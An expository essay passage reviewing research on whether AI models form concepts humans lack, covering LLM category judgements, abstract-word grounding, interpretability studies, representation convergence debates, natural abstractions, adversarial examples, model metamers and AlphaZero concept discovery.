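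In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used these ratings, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, to test more than 40 language models. They sorted the items into groups with k-means, which puts each item in the group with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. They then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

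The models did much worse on typicality, and for most of them the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. However, this figure is for input embeddings, where a word has the same embedding in every sentence, so it doesn't show that later layers also fail to represent an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash. If they do fail, the label "fruit" could accurately describe what a model groups together but mislead us about which members it treats as central. That would matter for predicting which fruit the model mentions first, though perhaps not for predicting whether it will call a squash a fruit.

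Shani and colleagues go further and argue that models and people form categories on different principles, with models compressing information efficiently and people keeping more nuance. They score a set of groups by adding its complexity to a multiple of its distortion, so that a lower score is better. For N items in groups of sizes n_c,

complexity = log₂N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂n_c

Complexity is how much, in bits, knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. With eight items, complexity is 0 if they are all in one group, 1 if they are in two groups of four, and 3 if each item has its own group. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, so small, tight groups have low distortion and high complexity.

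The models' groups score better than the human categories, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Distortion depends on distances between the model's embeddings, and k-means chooses groups to keep those distances small. People didn't form categories such as "furniture" to do that. Any groups based only on those distances would also beat the human categories, so the result is weak evidence that people and models form categories on different principles.

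### Words without a picture

All of these comparisons involve things people can see or touch, except for a few of Rosch's categories. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied abstract words such as "justice". They asked 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 words, as people had done in an earlier study. They sorted the answers into four types: sensory or physical, emotional or internal, social, and verbal association. Someone asked about art, for example, might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, or the word "creativity".

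For each type of answer, the study measured whether the words that often drew it from people also often drew it from models. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 or so between two groups of people. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different types of answer, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned feelings and other internal states less often. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

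The human figures are group averages, which smooth out individual quirks. One person's list of four properties would match the group much less closely than 0.97, so the gap between a model and a single person is smaller than in these figures. But each model's answers were also averaged, over ten runs, and random variation is unlikely to explain why all 21 models differed from people in the same direction.

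The results changed in a third experiment, when the researchers asked about these properties directly. The models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 for how strongly they related to colour, emotion, morality and eleven other qualities. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. So a model may rate "grief" highly for emotion but mention feelings unprompted less often than people do. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar pattern in ratings of about 4,442 concepts, with weaker agreement on sensory and motor qualities than on others.

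Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two versions of Google's Gemma 3. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features whose activations correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8 for most of these qualities. Turning up the best feature for social content in the smaller model increased its social answers by 14.7%. Some of these features also fired on unrelated words, and the researchers call this evidence exploratory. Still, it suggests that human labels can roughly fit a model's features even when the model uses them differently from people. A researcher can describe that difference without a new concept, by saying that the model relies more on associations between words and less on feelings than people do.

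### Can people describe what better models learn?

Researchers can also show people a model's features and ask what they are. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) did this for six vision models, using features from sparse autoencoders. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where it fired, and a synthetic image designed to activate it as much as possible. In one experiment, they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to fire. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The final data included about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed attention checks and similar tests.

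Colin and colleagues avoided the usual test, in which people see examples of images that do and don't activate a unit and then choose which of two new images activates it. People can often choose correctly by ruling out the wrong image. When the researchers replaced the informative examples with images from the middle of the activation ranking, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Accounting for this reversed the earlier ranking of the two networks.

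The new tests gave these results:

| Model | Score for clicks (chance is 50) | Similarity of different people's descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B and ViT-S are classifiers trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on large collections of images without a fixed list of classes and then used for many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, the classifier of about the same size. The DINOv2 results show that confidence can mislead, because people were most confident about its features but worst at locating them and agreeing on what they were.

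Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability, but their data can't quite show that because they tested only six models. With so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant, and some of the correlations they dismiss were large. For example, models that were better at dividing an image into objects and regions tended to have features that people described less accurately, with a correlation of −0.77. There could be a real trade-off that the study was too small to confirm. The study does show that a more capable vision model doesn't automatically have features that are easier to describe.

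Grouping things as people do seemed to make a model's features easier for people to locate. The correlation was 0.84 for agreement with people on THINGS, and 0.71 for agreement on the broad-category triplets from Muttenthaler and colleagues, though the second was not significant. Agreement on fine distinctions made no clear difference. A feature's concentration was an even better predictor, with people doing best on features that fired in one small part of an image.

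Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. If so, these features would be good candidates for M−H. But a feature that activates across a whole image can be hard to point to even if it represents something familiar. For example, a participant who understood that a feature represented "taken indoors" still wouldn't know where to click. The participants were also members of the public who spent 10 to 13 minutes on the whole study, so their failure to describe a feature doesn't show that a specialist with more examples would fail too.

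## Whether different learning systems arrive at the same concepts

Some researchers expect all capable learners to end up with much the same concepts, because they are all learning about the same world. This is the main objection to Hewitt and colleagues' premise that machines and people have different concepts. If these researchers are right, M−H should shrink as models improve, whereas Hewitt and colleagues expect it to grow. The objection succeeds only if models agree with people as well as with one another, and most of the evidence is about agreement between models.

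### Why models might converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows on a wall. In the analogy, a photograph and a caption are both shadows of the same scene, so a network that learned enough from either should come to represent the scene.

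"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different neural networks to arrive at similar representations. A representation that works for many tasks has to meet more demands than one that works for a few, so fewer representations are possible. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, so a huge network is less likely to learn an elaborate representation that other networks don't share.

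These reasons apply to networks that have to do many things. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one purpose may find a shortcut that other systems don't share. The usual candidates for concepts that people lack come from Go and chess programs, which are built for one purpose, so the hypothesis could be true of language models even if those programs do have such concepts.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which pictures and text lead to exactly the same representation. Suppose that a network learns which things occur together, and that the similarity between its representations of a and b comes to match, apart from a constant,

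log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is how often a and b appear together, and P(a) × P(b) is how often they would by chance. If cups appear in 10% of scenes, saucers in 5% and both in 4%, the result is log₂(0.04/0.005) = 3. If captions mentioned everything in every scene, the frequencies would be the same in text, and a network trained on captions would also arrive at 3.

Real captions leave things out. Suppose writers who mention a cup seldom mention the saucer, so that saucers appear in 1.5% of captions and both appear in only 0.5%. The result is then log₂(0.005/0.0015), or about 1.7. Huh and colleagues recognise this limit, noting that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that a description may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. In a preliminary test, they found that language models matched vision models more closely when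 the captions were more detailed.

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two models, Huh and colleagues give both the same items and look at which other items each model places nearest. Suppose that one item's ten nearest neighbours in the first model and its ten nearest in the second have four members in common. That item scores 4/10 = 0.4. The score for the two models is the average over all n items:

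score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of k items nearest to item i in models A and B.

The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are. Suppose that in model A a cello is at distance 1 from a violin, a harp at 2 and a drum at 10, while in model B the distances are 1, 9 and 10. With k = 2, the violin scores a perfect 1, because its two nearest neighbours are the cello and the harp in both models. But model A represents the harp as much more similar to the violin than model B does.

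Huh and colleagues used this measure on 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than the weak ones were. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it tended to share with the vision models.

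However, the scores reached only 0.16, which is fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Choosing neighbours at random would give about 0.01, so the models clearly share some structure. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 reflects noise or major differences.

### Correcting for the size of the models

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is an alternative to neighbour overlap for comparing models. For each model, it builds a table of how similar every item is to every other item, then measures how well the two tables match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that scores like CKA can rise with the size of the models even when the models have nothing in common.

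Part of the problem is width, the number of values in each activation. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated activations are nearly at right angles to each other, so each item resembles itself and hardly anything else. Two similarity tables with this pattern look alike whatever the models have learned. Depth is also a problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer models give 1,600, so deeper models have more chances to score well by luck.

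To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, repeat the whole comparison, and note the best score. After doing this many times, they take a threshold τ that chance scores rarely exceed. A real score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose that a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large pair scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.44. The corrected scores are 0.15/0.75 = 0.20 and 0.11/0.56 ≈ 0.20. The large models looked more alike, but all of the increase was due to their size.

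Gröger and colleagues applied the correction for chance similarity to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that measure depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on the model's width. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to which, but not on distances or the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic representation hypothesis.

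A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but isn't zero, and the correction may go too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the threshold is the highest chance score across all layers, which may not come from the layers where the models really match. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each model, the corrected trend stayed positive. They therefore regard convergence in the overall arrangement as an open question, which seems right.

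*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two, the paper links all the items for each model into one network with the shortest possible total link length, then counts how many links two models share. More capable models shared more links even after the correction, but the trend flattened as the researchers also required link lengths to match.

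This suggests that distance matters more than the difference between local and global. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour. So the new measure mostly repeats the old one with k = 1, and provides little independent evidence that the overall arrangement is converging.

### Broad agreement and fine disagreement

Almost all of these comparisons used only 1,024 pictures and captions. In such a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a sports car may include any other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used much larger collections, which could contain closer matches for both models. The vision model's nearest neighbours might then be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be captions that name the same car model.

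The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable when the researchers always compared the nearest 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they think the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found was really agreement about broad categories.

Shi and colleagues reply that part of this fall comes from scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' explanation that the test becomes more demanding. But a larger collection did not make a fall inevitable, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

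Better descriptions only partly closed the gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues used another AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labelled photographs, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. When they compared how models ranked all the pairs of pictures by similarity, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between two vision models.

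It's also uncertain whether language models continue to agree more with vision models as they become more capable. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many released after the original study. The newer models did better than the older ones on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but they didn't agree more with vision models. The trend partly continued when capability was measured with tests closer to predicting text. The study compared all the language models with the same vision models, so better vision models might have revealed more agreement.

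So far, models trained on pictures and models trained on text seem to agree about broad categories but not about finer groupings. The difference doesn't have to involve unfamiliar concepts. Grouping pictures of cars by viewing angle gives different results from grouping them by make, but both groupings can be described in ordinary English.

### Natural abstractions

Whereas the Platonic hypothesis starts from what networks have in common, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, starts from the world and asks which summaries of it any learner would find useful. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that a small amount of information about a system usually captures everything about it that is relevant far away. In his view, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of learners will find roughly the same ones.

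*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a detailed review of the idea, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The exact movement of each hair on the cat has no effect that the mouse could predict, but where the cat is and which way it is moving matter a great deal. A dog or a robot watching the chase would probably track the cat's position and direction too.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into a definition. A latent variable is something that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two well-separated samples of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of all the molecules in each sample, and let Λ be the temperature. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

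- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know the temperature, the molecules in one sample tell you nothing more about those in the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). You can work out the temperature from either sample alone.

In practice both conditions hold only approximately, and the results allow for small errors.

Suppose that Alice thinks in terms of temperature and Bob has never heard of it. Bob uses some other variable, Λ′, that also satisfies mediation, so the two samples are independent when Λ′ is fixed. Yet the temperature of the first must always equal the temperature of the second, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Fixing Λ′ therefore fixes the temperature, so Bob can work out the temperature from the variable he already uses.

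Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could choose the complete state of either sample as his Λ′, since each satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each sample alone determines her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

This is the best theoretical argument that machine concepts should be translatable, but it rests on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and agree on how to divide what they observe into those two parts. Go players and AlphaGo didn't make the same predictions about who would win from a given position, so the theorem doesn't apply to what AlphaGo knew about winning that the players didn't. A system may also have no natural latent.

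Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that learners share information, and they may still divide that information into different concepts. Chan and colleagues use the example of a turning gear, where any small patch reveals the speed of rotation, the temperature, and any mixture of the two. A network could store speed plus temperature as one number and speed minus temperature as another. Anyone could calculate the temperature from these numbers, but the word "temperature" would describe neither of them. To rule out such mixtures, the hypothesis must also claim that the abstractions learners use form a roughly discrete set.

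Chan and colleagues also distinguish the claim that all learners draw on the same stock of natural abstractions from the claim that any general learner can acquire the whole stock. Ruling out permanently alien concepts requires both claims, because learners could share a stock but each learn a different part of it, with little overlap. Someone who has never seen snow, for example, lacks the concept but will pick it up after a few examples. The hypothesis therefore allows for concepts in M−H, but predicts that humans can learn them unless they are too complex for a human brain.

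Researchers have found mixed evidence that different networks learn the same things. Image networks often develop similar features, but some features appear in one network and not in another. In one experiment on small mathematical tasks, networks with the same design learned different representations, even when they saw the data in the same order.

They also criticised the mathematics, much of which was still informal. Wentworth told them that one proof he had hoped to use was wrong, and that there was an 80% chance the claim itself was false. The 2025 theorems improve on this by giving exact conditions and allowing for error, but they don't show that the concepts in a trained network meet those conditions.

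### From agreement among models to agreement with people

Suppose that convergence among models turned out to be strong. Here are the four things most similar to a bat according to two invented models and a group of people:

| | Four nearest neighbours of "bat" |
|---|---|
| Model A | owl, moth, swallow, cave |
| Model B | owl, moth, swallow, mouse |
| People | mouse, rat, squirrel, owl |

The models score 0.75 with each other, but people score only 0.25 with model A and 0.5 with model B. The models have converged on flying animals, while people mostly chose small mammals. Comparing only the models would not have shown this difference.

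People have both concepts in this example, but Pierucci and colleagues point out that two separately trained models could converge on a distinction people have no adequate description of. This is a serious gap in the argument from convergence. Language models may also agree because they were trained in similar ways, rather than because they describe the same world, just as two students may give the same wrong answer because they used the same textbook. The models learn from overlapping text, mostly with the same kind of network, by predicting the next token. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough to explain why vision and language models agree about broad categories.

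Shared data can also bring models closer to people, since people wrote the text and took most of the photographs. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning, so models may become human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. But then the agreement would depend on how people currently build models, and would give little reason to expect similar agreement from a system that learned mainly by playing games against itself or running its own experiments.

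Comparisons between models and people give mixed results. Huh and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours. They got roughly the same arrangement by counting how often colours appear near each other in photographs. But for abstract words such as "justice", Chlapanis and colleagues found that models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

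Brain recordings offer another way to compare models with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws a prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If scale, ability and training push models towards a representation that brains share, each should also make models match brain activity more closely. Pierucci and colleagues describe a related proposal, that features found in many separately trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses. If so, agreement among models would be some evidence of agreement with people. But a match with brain activity would not show which concept the model and the person share, because many different concepts could produce similar patterns.

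More direct evidence would come from giving the same items to people and to several models, then comparing how much people agree with each other, how much models agree with each other, and how much people agree with models. If people agreed with models about as much as with each other, that would support the convergence argument. The items would need to include close comparisons, such as many kinds of car, because agreement is easiest on broad categories. The models should also share as little data and design as possible.

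Similar groupings wouldn't show that models and people use a concept in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some measured alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and that a better version of the hypothesis would look at what representations do in particular tasks. That means testing Freiesleben's second condition, functional role, in each model.

The same methods could also produce evidence against convergence with people. A feature would be a strong candidate for M−H if it appeared in models with different data and designs, had the same effect on the output in each, and researchers still could not describe it after careful attempts. They could then try to teach it to people, which would help show whether it was merely unfamiliar.

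## Concepts that models have and people lack

The best candidates for M−H, the concepts that models have and people lack, come from image classifiers, which use patterns that people don't notice, and from game-playing programs, which find plans that experts miss. These patterns and plans are clearly useful. It's less clear whether the information behind them takes the form of concepts, and whether people could use it.

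### Useful patterns that people don't notice

An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a network give the wrong answer. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes the best-known case. Researchers changed a photograph of a panda by amounts too small to see, and a classifier labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

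Tiny changes can do this because a picture contains so many numbers. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, each from 0 to 255. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. Moving every number by 2, in whichever direction raises the total, adds 3,072 × 2 × 0.001 ≈ 6.1. Moving them in random directions would typically change the total by about 0.1, because most of the changes would cancel out.

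Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that help to identify objects. Many researchers had regarded such examples as errors caused by noise in the training data or by the geometry of high-dimensional inputs. The paper uses "feature" to mean any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, and not a component of a network's activations.

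Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. An image feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average over many images x. It is robust if the average stays positive even after someone makes the worst possible alteration to each image, within a small limit. For example:

- A measure of ear shape averages 0.8, and no allowed alteration can lower it by more than 0.1. It stays at 0.7 or above, so it's useful and robust.
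- A measure of some faint texture averages 0.5, but an allowed alteration can lower it by 2. It can fall to −1.5, where it points to the wrong animal, so it's useful but non-robust.

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both. To find out how much the non-robust features contribute on their own, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They took each training picture, for example of a dog, chose a target class, such as "frog", and altered the picture slightly so that the classifier labelled it "frog". A person would still see a dog.
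3. They changed the picture's label to "frog". The new training set therefore looked mislabelled to people.
4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone, then tested it on normal pictures with the correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways, either at random for each picture or by a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a frog. These are the accuracies on normal test pictures:

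| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The bottom row has the lowest scores of the three but is the best evidence, because under the fixed rule every picture of a dog is labeled "frog". A network that learned only from what people can see would call every normal dog a frog and score 0%. The new classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a great deal from the alterations. With random targets, the visible content is nearly useless for predicting the label, though the alterations can carry faint traces of visible features, which may account for a small part of the 63.3%.

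Different networks also seem to share these features. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. To find out why, Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs. The better a design learned from the relabelled pictures, the more often examples made for the original network also fooled a normally trained network of that design.

They conclude that explanations of such models can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. If a classifier recognises a dog partly by its ears and partly by a faint texture, "it saw the ears" leaves out part of the reason. This is a good argument that familiar labels can be incomplete, but a person might understand a description of the texture without being able to see it.

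### Real patterns or artefacts

Buckner asks whether these features belong to the world or to the way networks process it. He thinks the debate has been too quick to divide patterns into signal and noise, because they could also be artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light came from, but there was no flare in the scene. Photographers know how lenses produce flares, so they aren't misled, but nobody has a similar theory for neural networks.

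Some real patterns are invisible to people. Many birds have a type of colour-detecting cell that people lack, so plumage that looks uniformly dark to us may have striking contrasts for them. Those contrasts could be essential to understanding a mating display.

What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. Lens flares can be artefacts, but J. J. Abrams wanted the ones in his first *Star Trek* film. A zoologist could ignore a texture that makes a classifier label an image "frog", but an engineer trying to correct the classifier couldn't.

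The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to illustrate an old puzzle about which concepts we should use for prediction. Something is grue if it is green before a certain time or blue after it. If that time is in the future, every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green". W. V. Quine replied that evolution has shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us a practical reason to trust our own categories but doesn't show that other categories would fail. A network doesn't share our evolutionary history, so it could learn categories that predict well but that no person would find natural.

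Buckner suggests that researchers work out which design choices produce which features, check whether a feature appears under very different methods, and test whether changing it has effects in the world. The last test works best where people want to control something. If changing a pattern in a protein changes how the protein folds, the pattern is probably real. The test works less well for recognition. Stripes are a good way to recognise zebras, even though painting them on a horse doesn't turn it into a zebra. Similarly, a frog texture could be useful for recognising frogs even though adding it to a picture of a dog doesn't turn the dog into a frog.

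### What later studies changed

Later work has in effect tried Buckner's second test, with mixed results. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks without labels on robust and non-robust features, then trained a simple classifier on what those networks had learned. They divided each score by the score for normal pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with ordinary labelled training and 0.141 with a diffusion model, which learns to restore noisy pictures. Robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861 respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning.

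This isn't a completely fair test, because both the robust and the non-robust features came from networks trained with labels. A pattern that helps to tell frogs from lorries may not help to restore a noisy picture. But the robust features did carry over to other tasks, so the difference probably matters. Non-robust features may still be real patterns in the data, but they are less generally useful than fur or ears.

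Some adversarial examples don't use such patterns. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and again found that networks could learn from it. They then checked whether an altered picture also changed the output of similar networks that had started from different random numbers. If it didn't, they treated the alteration as exploiting a "bug" in one network. Small rotations, crops and colour changes usually undid the effect of these bugs. After such changes, about 86% of pictures designed not to fool other networks got their original labels back, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the false one. The smallest alterations tended to exploit bugs, and larger ones mostly used features that the networks shared.

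Another part of the original study has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also tried to make pictures with mainly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on them produced a classifier that was much harder to fool. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, the classifier got only 2.0% of attacked pictures right, compared with 61.6% for a network given adversarial training (training on altered pictures with their original labels). They found that the supposedly robust pictures still contained non-robust features. So researchers haven't cleanly separated the features people can see from the features people can't.

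Some of these features may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small parts of familiar things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, existing words would describe them well. And people can sometimes tell what classifiers respond to. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at images that seemed to be nonsense and guessed, much better than chance, which labels a computer would give them.

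It's also unclear how much non-robust features matter when nobody is attacking a model. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether these features can mislead classifiers on unaltered photographs. If they can, people will need to know about them to explain everyday mistakes too.

### Pictures that only the network recognises

Networks can also ignore differences that are obvious to people. Vision scientists use the word metamers for two mixtures of light that look the same colour but contain different wavelengths. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

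Researchers recorded a network's activations at one stage for a normal picture. They then started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations there. Suppose a stage keeps only the sum of two numbers. The inputs (3, 1) and (0, 4) both give 4, so they lead to the same result at every later stage, however different they look to us.

People sorted each picture into one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could recognise metamers from the early stages of ten vision networks, but were close to guessing on metamers from the last stages. Many of these looked like noise, yet the networks still classified them as they did the original pictures. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results, and so did vision networks trained without labels. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but still harder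 than normal pictures.

A network's "cat" category may therefore include patterns that look nothing like a cat. The label fails the first of Freiesleben's conditions, at least in its stricter form, because the representation is active when no cat is present. This may not matter much in practice, because such images don't occur among ordinary photos.

Metamers are also poor evidence for concepts that machines share and people lack, because other networks usually couldn't recognise a network's metamers either. The easier those metamers were for other networks to recognise, the easier they were for people. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch between networks and people is specific to each network. People might have quirks of their own, but this method can't test for them because nobody can generate metamers for a person's brain. Changes to training and design made the networks'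 metamers more recognisable, which suggests that the networks' quirks aren't inevitable.

The study also found that networks that predicted brain activity better did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. This complicates the use of brain recordings to compare models with people, because a network can match the brain well on ordinary images and still group other images in ways that make no sense to people.

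### From move 37 to AlphaZero

AlphaGo's move 37 is the usual example of M−H in games. Anyone can describe the move by naming a point on the board, but people lacked a reason to play there. A surprising move is still weak evidence for an unfamiliar concept, because a program can find such a move in several ways. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. The paper counts both the second and the third as M−H, so a new use of an old idea is enough.

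Chess is a good place to look for such knowledge, because people have studied it for centuries and computers play it far better than any person. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It consists of a network, which estimates how good each move is and who will win, and a search that uses those estimates to look ahead.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) first looked for the overlap, M∩H. They trained linear probes for human chess concepts on every layer of the network and at many points in its training. They had defined more than a hundred of these concepts themselves, such as having both bishops, and took others from the chess program Stockfish, such as king safety. Many were easy to read from the trained network but not from the raw input or an untrained network. Most appeared quite suddenly after about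 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also used the number of each type of piece to predict the network's evaluation of a position, and the resulting relative piece values were close to those that beginners learn.

A probe trained to predict Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's activations made some of its worst errors in 12 positions where it rated White too highly. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's score didn't need to include that capture, because its search would find it anyway. AlphaZero's network seems to look a little further ahead. "The score once the exchange is over" may therefore be a better label than "the score", and it uses no new concept.

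As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations at first matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely, but the match weakened late in training. Most of the patterns that an automatic method found in the later layers remained unexplained. They could be unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones missing from the researchers' list. The probes show only correlations, so they don't establish which concepts AlphaZero uses.

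M also varies between versions of the same program. In one common opening, two training runs gave one reply about 90% of their preference, while two others strongly preferred another. Many players consider the two moves equally good, so the difference needn't reflect different concepts.

### Finding something new to teach

Schut and colleagues then searched for M−H itself. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. Because nobody could supply labels for an unknown concept, they compared the plan that AlphaZero's search preferred with plans that it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ is the activation at some point in the preferred plan and z⁻ is the activation at the same point in a rejected one, they looked for a vector v with

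v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step,

while keeping ‖v‖₁, the total size of the numbers in v, as small as possible. For some concepts they reversed the inequality, because a good plan may avoid something.

In an invented case with two steps and three numbers per step, the preferred plan gives (2, 1, 3) and then (4, 1, 2), and the rejected one gives (1, 1, 3) and then (2, 2, 2). A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality but be useless, so this example also requires a margin of 1. The vector (1, 0, 0) then works, with differences of 1 and 2. The vector (1, −1, 0) also works, but its total size is 2 rather than 1, so the method would choose (1, 0, 0).

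The researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one. Ideas that distinguish the two versions are likely to be advanced.

Many of the resulting vectors represented nothing general, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained this student to imitate the final version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. The student improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

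To test whether a concept was new, they fed human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network. In the two layers they used, AlphaZero's games produced activations that spanned about 5% and 3% more dimensions. For each concept, they then calculated

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games,

where the error is how badly a given number of those directions reconstructs v. They kept a concept only if the result was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed another 27.1% of what was left, so out of 1,000 candidates only 17 or 18 would survive both stages.

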